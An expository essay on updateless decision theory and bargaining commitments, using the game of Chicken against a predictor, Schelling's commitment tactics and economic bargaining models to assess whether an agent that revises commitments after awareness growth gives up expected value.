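# Does revoking a bargaining commitment give up expected value when an agent discovers new types of counterpart?

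## The bargaining game and the question it raises

In bargaining, an agent can sometimes do better by giving up its freedom to back down. A union leader who has publicly sworn to refuse any raise under 5% is harder to talk down to 4% than one who has sworn nothing, because the employer knows that breaking the oath would hurt her. Game theorists call this a commitment, meaning a policy that an agent fixes in advance and intends to keep even when breaking it would later benefit the agent. A commitment works only if the counterpart gives way. An employer who would rather close the plant than pay 5% will close it if the union leader keeps her oath.

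A union leader who knows that such employers exist can allow for them before she makes any commitment. The case is harder when an agent commits without ever having thought of such a counterpart and then meets one. Should she drop the commitment? And if she is disposed to drop it, does that disposition lower her average payoff?

*Open-minded updatelessness*, a July 2023 post by Macé, Clifton and Kollin on the web forum LessWrong, describes and recommends a way for a committed agent to reconsider in such a case. A commenter called Dagon objected that any mechanism for revoking or changing a commitment gives up value, at least in the common formulation of the problem. Macé, Clifton and Kollin replied that an agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense if it re-evaluates its commitment using the probabilities it should have had at the outset. After several exchanges, neither side was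 sure exactly where the other disagreed.

Both were arguing about one small game, with numbers in it.

### Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road. Each can swerve or keep going straight ("dare"). If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If both swerve, they tie. If both dare, they crash, which is the worst result for both. A common textbook version puts winning at +1, a tie at 0, losing at −1 and a crash at −1,000.

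Each driver's best action depends on what they believe the other will do. Swerving is better against a driver who will dare (−1 beats −1,000), and daring is better against a driver who will swerve (+1 beats 0). Leaving aside drivers who choose at random, the game has two stable outcomes. In each, one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the outcome in which they are the one who dares.

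Suppose one driver wrenches off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other driver. She can no longer swerve, so he must choose between −1 and −1,000. He swerves, and she wins because she made her own options worse. Shouting "I won't swerve" would have helped her much less, because a driver who still has a wheel has every reason to swerve once she sees that the other car isn't turning. According to an article in the New Statesman, it can be rational in this game to appear irrational, for instance by pretending to be drunk.

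The trick works only if the other driver learns about the missing wheel in time, would rather lose than crash, and still has a steering wheel of his own. The first condition fails in Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviets build a doomsday machine to deter an attack but plan to announce it a few days later, which turns out to be too late. *The Commitment Races problem*, an earlier essay that Macé and colleagues quote, describes what happens when everyone understands how the trick works. Whoever commits first wins, so each agent wants to commit before the other does, and therefore before it has done much thinking. If both throw out their wheels at once, the result is a disaster for both. In that essay, who is "first" depends on whether an agent learns of the other's commitment while it is still free to adapt to it, and not necessarily on who commits earlier in time.

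### A predictor in the other car

Macé and colleagues keep the two cars but do away with the wheel-throwing. One driver is called Alice. The other is a predictor, which foresees perfectly how Alice would respond to anything it does. The predictor moves first, by daring or swerving. Alice sees its move and then makes her own. Her payoffs are:

- 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves
- −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves
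- −10 if both dare.

(The fourth outcome, in which both swerve, comes about only if Alice answers a swerve with a swerve. She has no reason to, since daring at that point gets her the 0, the best result she can have.)

The predictor moves first, so if it dares, Alice must choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10. If she would swerve, the predictor benefits from daring. But if it foresees that she would dare in response, it swerves to avoid a crash. Alice is therefore effectively first in the commitment race, even though she moves second, because the predictor adapts its move to how she would respond.

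More exactly, the predictor adapts to Alice's policy, which is a rule that gives her action after each thing she might observe. She might observe a swerve or a dare, and has two replies to each, so she has four policies. Each is written as two letters, with her reply to a swerve first and her reply to a dare second. For example, *dd* is "always dare" and *ds* is "dare if it swerves, swerve if it dares". The predictor's best response depends only on the second letter. It dares against *ds* and *ss*, and swerves against *dd* and *sd*.

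The policy *dd* is odd because once the predictor has dared, Alice would be nine points better off swerving, and nothing she does then can change the predictor's move. Yet if *dd* is her policy, the predictor never dares, and she gets 0. The paper compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, according to its forecast of the player's choice.

An agent who decides afresh at each moment, based on everything she has seen so far, cannot get the benefit of *dd*. When dared, she compares −1 with −10 and swerves. The predictor knows she will, so it dares, and she gets −1 every time. An updateless agent instead picks the policy that is best by her prior, the probabilities she holds before observing anything, and follows it even after observations that would favour another action. Judging a policy by the prior is called judging it ex ante.

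In *Open-minded updatelessness* the quantity that Alice maximises is

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) · u(o),

where σ is a policy, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, u(o) is what an outcome is worth to her, and p(σ → o) is the probability of that outcome supposing that she follows σ. Decision theorists disagree about how to read "supposing that", but against a perfect predictor the readings the authors mention give the same sums. If Alice is certain that her counterpart is a predictor of the kind just described, *dd* leads to the outcome worth 0 with probability 1 and *ds* leads to the outcome worth −1 with probability 1. She commits to always daring, and never has to make good on it.

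### Two types of counterpart

This conclusion depends heavily on that certainty. In game theory, a player's "type" is whatever others cannot see about the player that determines how the player will behave. In the paper, the predictor has two possible types. The Normal type, described so far, predicts Alice's policy and makes the best response to it. The Crazy type dares whatever her policy is.

The name "Crazy" is a bit unfortunate, because a Crazy type need not be irrational. It may have unusual preferences that make daring the better action for it in every case, and the paper cites a model in which evolution produces such players. The definition also covers a predictor that dares by mistake, or because it wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. The paper concedes that a literal Crazy type may be quite unlikely in this particular game. Similar types are more plausible in richer bargaining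 problems, where a counterpart may have committed itself because of a principle of fairness that the agent has never thought of. *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AI systems each resolve to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One draws the line at demands above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other at demands above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula for dividing a surplus. When they meet years later, each faces a counterpart that will not yield, though neither is deranged.

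Suppose first that Alice has always known about both types but doesn't know which one is in the other car. Let p be her probability that the other driver is a Crazy type.

| Alice's policy | Against a Normal type | Against a Crazy type | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare (*dd*) | It foresees this and swerves: 0 | Both dare: −10 | −10p |
| Swerve after a dare (*ds*) | It foresees this and dares: −1 | It dares, she swerves: −1 | −1 |

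We can drop the other two policies because *ss* yields −1 in every case, as *ds* does, and *sd* does worse than *dd* against a Normal type and no better against a Crazy one.

The first row, for always daring, is (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p. The second row, for swerving after a dare, is −1 for every p, because both types of predictor dare if Alice will swerve. Swerving after a dare is therefore the better policy when −1 > −10p, which means p > 1/10. At p = 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5 and swerving is worth −1, so Alice should commit to daring. At p = 0.5, always daring is worth −5, so she should not commit to it.

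The one-in-ten threshold depends on the payoffs. It is the gap between winning and yielding divided by the gap between winning and crashing, which here is 1 over 10. With the textbook payoffs, the same game has a threshold of 2 over 1,001, or about one in five hundred. The worse the crash, the smaller the chance of a Crazy type that Alice can disregard.

The case of Alice with p = 0.05 shows what being updateless requires of an agent. She has committed to always daring, and the predictor dares too. A Normal type would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so she can now be certain that she is facing a Crazy type and that she will crash unless she swerves. She dares anyway and gets −10, when swerving would have given her −1.

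Keeping the commitment looks irrational once Alice is facing a crash, but she had already included that possibility in her prior. If her 5% is accurate, a hundred such games bring her about five crashes and ninety-five wins, for a total of −50. If she instead swerves after every dare, she faces a hundred dares and ends on −100. She can't get the wins without accepting the crashes, because a Normal type that foresaw her swerving in the bad cases would dare in the good ones too. Dagon and the authors agree that an agent can rationally make a commitment and later regret it without the commitment having been a mistake.

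### Uncertainty and unawareness

The dispute starts when the Crazy type is missing from Alice's prior altogether.

The paper's everyday example is a board game. A player who doesn't know which cards her opponent holds is uncertain, but she can list the possible hands, put rough odds on them and play accordingly. Suppose that halfway through the evening her opponent makes a move she thinks is illegal, and he shows her the paragraph in the rulebook that allows it. She had never thought of this rule, so her plans didn't account for it even as a small risk. When she reads the paragraph, she undergoes awareness growth, which means she comes to conceive of a possibility that had no place in her earlier probabilities. This is different from learning which of the possibilities already on her list is true.

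Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, redistributes probability among the hypotheses an agent already has. It cannot add a new one, so it works for the opponent's cards but not for the unread rule. In the game of Chicken, suppose Alice has committed to always daring and gave the Crazy type some probability p above zero. If her opponent dares, she divides the probability that the opponent is a Crazy type and dares, which is p, by the total probability of a dare. That total is also p, because a Normal type would have swerved. The result is 1, so she concludes that she is facing a Crazy type. If Alice has only ever conceived of Normal types, her prior probability of a dare is zero, and applying the rule would require dividing by zero.

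The gap is general. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, writes that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how beliefs should respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how they should respond to new possibilities. Macé and colleagues therefore have Alice form a new prior over the longer list of types, instead of updating on the dare in the usual way. This revised prior consists of the probabilities she now thinks she should have had at the outset, had she been aware of what she is aware of now. Their model assumes some method for arriving at these probabilities.

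The question comes from a worry about artificial intelligence. Early AI systems with broad, human-like ability might come under pressure to commit before their rivals do, and so might commit before they have thought of important possibilities, such as the ideas of fairness that a bargaining counterpart could hold. The question is what an agent that has already committed in this way should do when it discovers what it missed.

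### The dare that Alice did not expect

They differ in the following case. Before the game, Alice has only Normal types in mind. Always daring is worth 0 to her and swerving after a dare is worth −1, so she commits to always daring. She doesn't think she is gambling, because nothing she has thought of could lead to a crash. Then the predictor, which she had not considered, dares.

This could not happen in the game as she pictured it. The paper assumes that the shock makes her think of the Crazy type, which the predictor knew about all along. It sets aside other explanations that might occur to her, such as that the predictor really swerved and her eyes have deceived her. She still has time to either hold, which means daring as she committed to do, or revise, which means swerving.

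A closed-minded agent keeps its original policy whatever it becomes aware of, so it holds. The authors favour what they call an ex-ante open-minded agent, which follows whichever available policy is best by its revised prior. If p is now the probability of a Crazy type in that revised prior, the values are the same as in the table, so holding is worth −10p and revising is worth −1. The agent therefore revises only when p is above 1/10. If it settles on p = 0.05, it holds even when this means crashing into a Crazy type, just as the fully informed Alice did.

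Swerving is a single act of abandoning a commitment, whereas Alice's revocability is a standing disposition to abandon commitments under certain conditions, which she has or lacks before any car comes into view. The predictor bases its prediction on this disposition. If Alice would hold to her commitment, a Normal type would have foreseen that and swerved, so a dare must have come from a Crazy type. If she would revise her commitment, a Normal type would have dared too, so she learns nothing from the dare about which type is in the other car.

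## The case that any way of revoking loses value

The idea behind Dagon's objection goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked how a buyer and a seller settle on a price when both would accept anything within a certain range rather than lose the deal. Neither can simply hold out, because each knows that the other would give way if he had to. Schelling answered that the advantage goes to the side that visibly cannot retreat, and wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it in practice all the time during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling 1980).

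### Why a way out weakens a commitment

In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, the seller knows this, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he won't go higher achieves little, since the seller knows he would rather go higher than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any price above $16,000, he now gains less than $4,000 from the purchase and loses $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away, and the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

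If the forfeit were only $2,000, the buyer would still come out $500 ahead by paying $17,500 and losing the bet, and a seller who works this out can hold out for almost $18,000. Schelling points to another weakness in the bet. If the third party is easy to reach and willing to deal, the seller could offer them a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing.

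Wage negotiations work the same way. Suppose a union has committed itself to a wage figure, and the talks then widen to include fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage. The union now has what Schelling calls an "out". In his view, merely having an out weakens the commitment, to the union's disadvantage, whether or not the union wanted one.

An opponent may also be able to undo a bargainer's commitment by showing him that he miscalculated it or that its terms are ambiguous. Schelling notes that the committed side is worse off for having been refuted. Alice's case is uncomfortably similar. If an agent drops its commitments when it discovers that it overlooked something, every counterpart has a reason to point out what it overlooked.

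Alice's policy of always daring is a threat in Schelling's sense because it works through the prospect of harm to both sides, and she would have no incentive to carry it out when the time came. Schelling observes that the more certain someone is to carry out such a threat, the less likely she is to have to. If Alice tries to avoid a crash by making her threat less certain, she may therefore face more dares.

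### Dagon's argument

Dagon never set his argument out as a list, but it comes to this:

1. The other driver is rational, and chooses according to what he believes Alice will do.
2. If he believes that she will dare whatever he does, he swerves, and she wins.
3. If he believes that she would abandon her commitment once he had committed himself, he dares.
4. Faced with his dare, she is better off swerving than crashing, so she swerves and loses.

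With the textbook payoffs, Alice gets +1 if her commitment is firm and −1 if it is revocable. In the game against the predictor, the corresponding payoffs are 0 and −1. Dagon uses "giving up value" to mean the difference between the two payoffs in each game.

By the fourth step, Alice is right to swerve. The loss comes earlier, when the other driver decides how to act against someone who can be made to swerve. Dagon makes the same point, saying that Alice is better off swerving once her opponent has committed himself, but worse off than if he had known her commitment was stronger.

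On this argument, any mechanism for revoking loses value because a revocable commitment must give way under some condition. A rational counterpart will bring that condition about, or convincingly fake it, if he can and if he gains when Alice gives way. This holds whether the mechanism is a small forfeit, a third party who is open to offers, or a policy of reconsidering after surprises.

Dagon limited his claim to "the common formulation of the problem", meaning ordinary Chicken. This has much the same conditions as the steering wheel trick. Alice must move first, and her opponent must be rational and recognise that she is committed.

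He put a number on the first two. He wrote that Alice should commit if she believes the odds are more than 1,000 to 1 that she is moving first against a rational opponent. That is roughly the break-even point if she would otherwise tie, because she risks about a thousand points to gain one. But Dagon also argues that a rational opponent dares unless she commits. Not committing then gets her −1, so odds of about 500 to 1 are enough, and his figure is, if anything, too cautious.

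The assumption about recognition matters because the loss depends entirely on what the opponent believes. In ordinary Chicken, Alice might look committed while keeping a spare steering wheel under the seat, and she would lose nothing if nobody knew about it. She can't do this against a perfect predictor, because it responds to her actual policy. In this respect, the game that Macé and colleagues chose is less favorable to revocable commitments than the one Dagon had in mind.

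### Regret without a mistake

Dagon and Macé's group agree that later regret doesn't make a commitment a mistake. This is Dagon's answer to anyone who objects that a commitment ending in a crash was obviously bad and that a rational agent would want to be able to undo it.

Schelling's house example shows why being able to undo a commitment wouldn't help. He mentions in passing a seller who withholds the house out of spite at the buyer's bet. Suppose that without the bet the two would settle at $18,000, leaving the buyer $2,000 better off. With the bet, he gains $4,000 from an ordinary seller and nothing from a spiteful one. If one seller in ten is spiteful, the bet is worth $3,600 on average, so he should make it. A buyer who then meets a spiteful seller will regret the bet, but he would be right to make it again next time.

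He may wish instead for a bet that he could cancel whenever a seller took offence. He would then still get the house from the spiteful seller, at a higher price. But the other nine sellers would then gain by taking offence too. If they all did so convincingly, he would be back to paying $18,000 every time and would gain $2,000 on average instead of $3,600. The buyer does regret the bet when he meets the spiteful seller, but a general policy of cancelling it when a seller takes offence would still lose him money.

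### Committing before learning

The same reasoning drives the race to commit first in Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless its reputation is at stake, so he calls these agents bullies and cowards.

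An agent like this has a reason to learn more before committing, since it will then commit more wisely. Kokotajlo worries that the race to commit first makes agents commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. They would collectively benefit from learning about the world and each other before binding themselves, but each benefits individually from going first. An agent can't rely on its intelligence to foresee the bad outcomes, because it has to commit before it has done the necessary thinking.

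The race to commit first supports Dagon's case. An agent that commits early but will reconsider once it knows more has not gone first, because a counterpart can commit later, wait for the agent to learn of it, and rely on the agent to adapt. To keep the advantage of going early, the agent has to keep its commitment despite at least some of what it learns afterwards. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once, and says there are strong incentives to do it as soon as possible.

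It also shows how firmness can harm both sides. Schelling described this problem in 1956. He imagined a culture in which "cross my heart" makes any offer absolutely binding. If the two sides bargain face to face, the first to say it wins. If they bargain by letter, and an offer binds its author as soon as he signs, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. They are then committed to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. Neither has been irrational, and each would have given way if he had heard from the other in time. Kokotajlo doesn't recommend racing to commit. He recalls that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and writes that he is now glad he couldn't commit to anything at the time.

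### Commitments that can be revoked at a price

Schelling argued by example, and economists later turned his idea into models. In several of these, a bargainer can revoke a commitment at a cost. These models are a useful test of Dagon's claim because one can lower that cost and see how the bargainer fares.

The first such model was Vincent Crawford's, in 1982. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, describes it as a two-stage game. Each side first announces a demand. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each side then decides whether to back down, which carries a cost. Each side learns its own cost after announcing its demand but before making this decision, and the cost is occasionally so high that backing down is impossible. Crawford found that when such extreme costs are not very likely, both sides make aggressive demands, each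 hoping to be stuck while the other is free to concede. If both are stuck, there is no deal.

Alice's opponent would recognise that a small chance of being unable to retreat is worth gambling on, provided the other side can still retreat.

Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, removed the uncertainty. Two bargainers each claim a share of a cake, and each knows what it would cost either of them to accept less than they claimed. If the claims add up to more than the cake, it is split by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains after subtracting the costs of backing down. Muthoo proved that under certain assumptions the game has a single equilibrium, and that a bargainer's share rises with her own marginal cost of revoking.

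The simplest case shows how much it rises. Let backing down cost bargainer 1 an amount k₁ for every unit of cake she concedes, and bargainer 2 an amount k₂. If their claims only just clash, giving up one more crumb costs bargainer 1 the crumb itself plus a penalty of k₁ crumbs, or 1 + k₁ in all. The Nash solution balances each side's loss from conceding against the share it has:

(1 + k₁)/x₁ = (1 + k₂)/x₂,

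where x₁ and x₂ are the two shares. Since these add up to 1,

x₁ = (1 + k₁)/(2 + k₁ + k₂).

This formula is a hand calculation for linear costs and values, while Muthoo's theorem is more general. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, each bargainer gets half. If bargainer 1's cost rises to 3 and the other's stays at 1, her share rises to 4/6, or two thirds. If her cost instead falls to almost nothing, she gets about a third.

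This also holds without the Nash solution, a formula for dividing the cake that leaves out how people reach a settlement. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaced it with a single round in which each side either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing. This game has a range of equilibria instead of one, but the range moves the same way. The table gives bargainer 1's share when bargainer 2's cost is fixed at 1, with both columns calculated for linear costs.

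| Bargainer 1's cost of conceding (k₁) | Her share in Muthoo's model | Her share in Dutta's model |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33% | 0–50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33–67% |
| 3 | 67% | 60–80% |
| 9 | 83% | 82–91% |

Neither side incurs these costs in equilibrium, because their claims are compatible and neither has to back down. The cost of retreating affects what bargainer 1 receives only by changing how much bargainer 2 dares to claim. For Dagon's purposes, this is about the best evidence available that lowering the cost of retreating leaves a bargainer with less even when she never retreats.

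Dutta's work adds two qualifications. First, a bargainer benefits from being harder to move than the other side. If both sides' costs of revoking grow without limit in a fixed ratio, their shares approach that same ratio, so two bargainers who are nearly and equally immovable still get half each. Second, a very high demand can backfire, because an opponent with so little to gain by conceding will stick to his own demand, as Dutta (2023) explains in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*.

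The harshest result comes from a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, which Miettinen also describes in his survey. In the model, trying to commit slightly reduces a bargainer's payoff and succeeds only with some probability. Suppose that probability is 0.9 and two bargainers would split a cake evenly if neither were committed. Each can try to commit to taking the whole cake or stay flexible. If the other side stays flexible, trying to commit is worth 0.95 of the cake before that reduction (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), and staying flexible is worth 0.5. If the other side tries to commit, trying as well is worth 0.095 before the reduction, and staying flexible is worth 0.05. So if the reduction is small enough, each does better by trying, whatever the other does. When both try, there is an 81% chance that both succeed and the cake is lost.

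A bargainer who stays flexible in this model gives up value, as Dagon says. But two bargainers who both take his advice end up with less than a tenth of the cake each, when they could have had half each. The model supports his advice for one agent, taking the others' behaviour as given, but it doesn't show that agents in general do better by being unable to revoke.

A later paper, *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), models commitments that wear off at random. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment decays, at which point they agree. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms. Commitments that don't last are less useful for taking a large share, which is again what Dagon would expect.

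### How far the evidence carries

People get less out of commitment than these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide €12. A proposer made an offer, and if the responder refused it, the proposer kept €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to reject anything below a stated amount. A self-interested responder should have demanded €10, the most that a self-interested proposer would concede. The responders mostly committed to about half of the €12.

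The same paper reports an experiment by Chen and colleagues that bears more directly on revocability. Responders chose a minimum offer and a penalty they would pay for going below it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make backing down unprofitable. This fits a milder form of Dagon's third premise, that people push harder against a commitment when they expect the other side to back down from it. The effect is in the direction he claims, though the laboratory results give little reason to expect it to be as large as he claims.

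An agent can also sometimes be free to go back on an offer without losing value. In *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) modelled a dispute in which one country proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. They then allowed the proposer to withdraw an offer after the other side had accepted it, and to ask for more. The outcome was the same. Accepting reveals that a country is reluctant to fight, but the proposer's original demand was already the most that a reluctant opponent would accept, so it had nothing to gain by reopening the deal.

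This was a freedom to abandon an agreement, not a threat as in Alice's case. When Fey and colleagues let the proposer keep bargaining after a refusal instead of fighting, the bargaining changed, though less so the more patient the players were. Dagon's "any mechanism" is therefore too broad as a claim about bargaining in general, but it holds where a counterpart can gain by triggering the mechanism, as a Normal type can in Chicken.

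The argument also needs a counterpart who is paying attention to Alice. In every model above, the other side adjusts its demands to how hard she is to move, and the loss from revocability comes through that adjustment. A Crazy type makes no adjustment. Dagon accepted that his conclusion could fail if the opponent might be irrational, but called this a huge change in the setup. Schelling's essay had already described the same problem without any irrationality. He wrote that if the person to be threatened has already committed himself, a threat cannot deter him and can only make the mutual disaster certain. Against such a driver, Alice's firmness turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 10, and the four premises give no way to weigh those nine points against the one point that firmness wins her from a Normal type.

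## The case that an open-minded agent loses nothing

To weigh nine points against one, Alice needs a probability for each type of driver, but she had none for Crazy types when the game began. Macé and colleagues have her take that probability from her revised prior. They argue that if it is above 1/10, Alice gives up no expected value by abandoning her commitment, although she does give up a point to every Normal type she meets.

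### What the open-minded agent does

Macé and colleagues use "time 0" for the point of view from which an agent decides to go updateless. For Alice, this is the start of the game. Each time an ex-ante open-minded agent later becomes aware of something new, it works out the prior it should have had at time 0 and switches to the best available policy under that prior.

The agent uses its current views to decide what beliefs it "should have had", so Alice at the wheel judges how likely she should earlier have thought Crazy types were. The definition doesn't specify how to make this judgment. In an example the paper calls unrealistic, she treats both types as equally likely, so p is 1/2.

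A policy is available if it agrees with everything the agent has already done. In Chicken this excludes nothing, because Alice has not yet moved. But suppose she had already passed a side road that would have kept her away from the other car but made her late, for a payoff of −0.5. She passed it because she expected 0 from always daring. If she now settles on p = 0.2, keeping to that policy is worth −2 and revising it is worth −1. The side road would have been better than either, but she can no longer take it, so she revises.

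Alice remains updateless because the restriction covers only her past actions, not her observations. When she values a policy, she still counts the cases in which the predictor would have swerved, even though she has seen it dare.

### Alice's three histories

In ordinary decision theory, an agent's history consists of what it has observed and done. Macé and colleagues add what it is aware of, so Alice has three possible histories when her turn comes.

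| History | What she has seen | Types she is aware of | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | A swerve | Normal | A Normal type foresees that she would hold |
| h₂ | A dare | Normal | Only in her imagination, before the game |
| h₃ | A dare | Normal and Crazy | A Crazy type dares, or a Normal type foresees that she would revise |

She never reaches h₂, because the model assumes that a dare makes her think of Crazy types. But when she asks herself at the start what she would do if the predictor dared, she is imagining h₂.

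Each of her policies now has three letters, one for each history. The first is *d*, since daring is her best reply to a swerve. The second is also *d*, because she committed at the start to answering a dare with a dare. In the game as she then pictured it, the predictor swerves only if she would do so. Only her action at h₃ is still open. If she holds, she follows *ddd*, and if she revises, she follows *dds*.

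A Normal type looks at the last letter, because its dare would actually take Alice to h₃. If it foresees *ddd*, it swerves, so Alice gets 0 and never finds out that Crazy types exist. If it foresees *dds*, it dares, because it knows the dare will make her think of Crazy types and then swerve. She gets −1. A Crazy type dares in either case.

The values are therefore the same as when Alice knew about both types from the start: −10p for holding and −1 for revising. The open-minded agent revises when p is above 1/10 and holds when p is below that. When it holds, an observer could not distinguish it from a closed-minded agent.

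### Players with different trees in mind

The formal model behind these histories comes from *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012). Game theorists usually draw a game as one tree whose branches are the possible moves. A player may not know where she is in the tree, but she knows the tree. Heifetz and colleagues use a full tree and smaller ones with branches missing. A player can be at a point in the full tree but be aware of only a smaller one.

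In Alice's game, the full tree begins with chance picking a Normal or a Crazy type. The smaller tree has only the Normal type. Alice starts with the smaller tree in mind. She keeps it if the predictor swerves, and sees the full tree if the predictor dares.

Heifetz and colleagues show that an agent who gives a branch probability zero can behave differently from one who has never conceived of it, so a single tree with a zero-probability branch can't always represent unawareness. In their example, a decision maker must choose between two policies, each of which is right in a different state of the world. An expert who knows the state recommends one of them. Both people lose 1 if she chooses wrongly, and the expert also loses 10 for a false recommendation. Suppose she has thought of the second state but gives it probability zero, and the expert recommends the policy that suits it. She infers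 that the second state has occurred, because the expert would lose too much by lying, and she follows his advice. If she has never conceived of the second state, she can't draw this inference, so she concludes that the expert has acted irrationally and ignores him.

A player in these games also can't foresee how her view of the game will change, so she expects to keep seeing the same tree even if the next move will reveal a different one. Heifetz and colleagues therefore warn against reading a strategy as a plan the player makes in advance. It is the modeller's list of what she would do at each point if she reached it. The predictor knows from the start that Alice would take the action given by the last letter of *dds*, but Alice doesn't.

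### How this differs from updating

The dare makes Alice aware of Crazy types, and it is also evidence about who is in the other car. The open-minded agent changes its prior to account for the new possibility, but it doesn't then update that prior on the dare when choosing what to do.

An agent that decides afresh at each moment updates on the dare, taking it as settled that the predictor has dared. This updating agent therefore swerves after any dare, whatever p is, and always gets −1. The table compares it with the other two agents, using the revised prior to calculate every value.

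| p | Closed-minded agent | Updating agent | Open-minded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Holds: −0.5 | Swerves: −1 | Holds: −0.5 |
| 0.5 | Holds: −5 | Swerves: −1 | Revises: −1 |

At p = 0.05, the updating agent is still 95% sure that she is facing a Normal type after she sees the other driver dare, but she swerves. The open-minded agent dares even though she is certain at that point that she is facing a Crazy type. She does better on average because the predictor gives way to her in the other 95% of games.

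Dagon doubted that Alice's discovery was more than an ordinary change in probabilities. He cited conservation of expected evidence, the rule that an agent can't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction. If Alice has always given Crazy types a probability of 0.05 and means to hold, she has a 5% chance of seeing a dare, after which she will be certain she faces a Crazy type, and a 95% chance of seeing a swerve, after which her probability will be zero. Her expected probability is therefore 0.05, where she started. If she expected to end up higher than that, Dagon argued, her prior must really have been something else.

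The paper answers that Alice expects no such thing, because at the start she hasn't thought of Crazy types. This seems right, since the rule limits how an agent can expect a probability to change, and Alice had no probability for Crazy types. But it doesn't help to decide what p should be once she needs a probability for them.

The open-minded agent has the best figure in both rows of the table because it always takes the better of −10p and −1, and the table uses the same p to score it. By construction, then, it loses no expected value under its revised prior. A further argument is needed to show that this prior, instead of the one Alice actually had, is the right one to score her by.

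### The closed-minded agent

Closed-mindedness has the advantage that the agent does what it said it would do, so a Normal type that foresees this always swerves. Macé and colleagues grant that closed-mindedness is consistent over time in this way, but they think it is clearly undesirable if the agent's prior left out something important. At p = 0.5, the closed-minded Alice would rather lose five points on average than one, only because she hadn't thought of Crazy types when she made her plan.

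Closed-mindedness may also leave the agent with no instruction to follow. Macé and colleagues imagine an agent that learns of a rule forbidding an action its plan requires. For example, a union leader might commit to calling a strike if the employer offers less than 5%, and then learn of a law against strikes in her industry. She can't keep her original policy, and it doesn't specify an alternative.

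The paper suggests that the agent could either be open-minded in just these cases or follow whichever possible policy is closest to the one it intended. Macé and colleagues don't consider the problem very serious, and it doesn't arise in Chicken, where Alice can still dare at h₃. But the second repair requires a way to measure closeness. An overtime ban resembles a strike in kind, while a mass resignation might be closer in how much it costs the employer. To choose between them, the union leader has to ask what the strike was for, which involves some of the reconsidering that closed-mindedness was supposed to rule out.

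### Deferring to a more aware self

In their reply to Dagon, the authors defended the revised prior as an attractive form of deference. Put in steps, their argument is:

1. When the agent chose its commitment, it knew that there might be relevant possibilities it hadn't thought of.
2. A version of the agent that is aware of more possibilities is a better judge of what the prior should have been.
3. So the right policy is the one that is best by the more aware version's prior, and an agent that switches to it gives up no expected value in the relevant sense.

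People often know that they haven't thought of everything. The philosopher Laurie Paul has written about decisions in which a person expects one of the options to transform her. Steele and Stefánsson (2022) argue in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning* that a person facing such a decision anticipates awareness growth.

Alice doesn't anticipate it, though. She begins by expecting a swerve with probability 1, and in this kind of game she can't suspect that her view of the game will change. Heifetz and colleagues need a more general model for someone who can. Their example is a doctoral student who can think of two dissertation topics. His professor, who has the same preferences, can point him to a book. The student doesn't know what topics the book contains, so his picture of the game includes placeholders for "something", with payoffs that make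 reading worthwhile. He reads the book and discovers a topic much better than either of his own.

The game of Chicken has no such placeholders, and Macé and colleagues acknowledge that modelling an agent's beliefs about its own future beliefs would take more machinery than they use. So they add the early self's knowledge of its limits to the game in words. The argument may not need this knowledge. If Alice never suspected she was missing anything, her early self did not defer to anyone, but her later self might still know better and be right to overrule it.

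Alice's later self plainly knows better about whether Crazy types exist. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson describes awareness growth as an increase in a person's capacity of discernment, which seems similar to an improvement in eyesight. Alice once saw only "the other driver", and she can now tell two kinds of driver apart. But she was also certain that the other driver would swerve, and her later self rejects that belief, so she has done more than refine her earlier view.

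Becoming aware of more could also make Alice a worse judge, because she might think of the wrong thing. The decision maker in the expert example could respond to the surprising advice by imagining a state of the world in which the expert's interests are opposed to hers, and so reject good advice. Macé and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the dare makes Alice think only of Crazy types.

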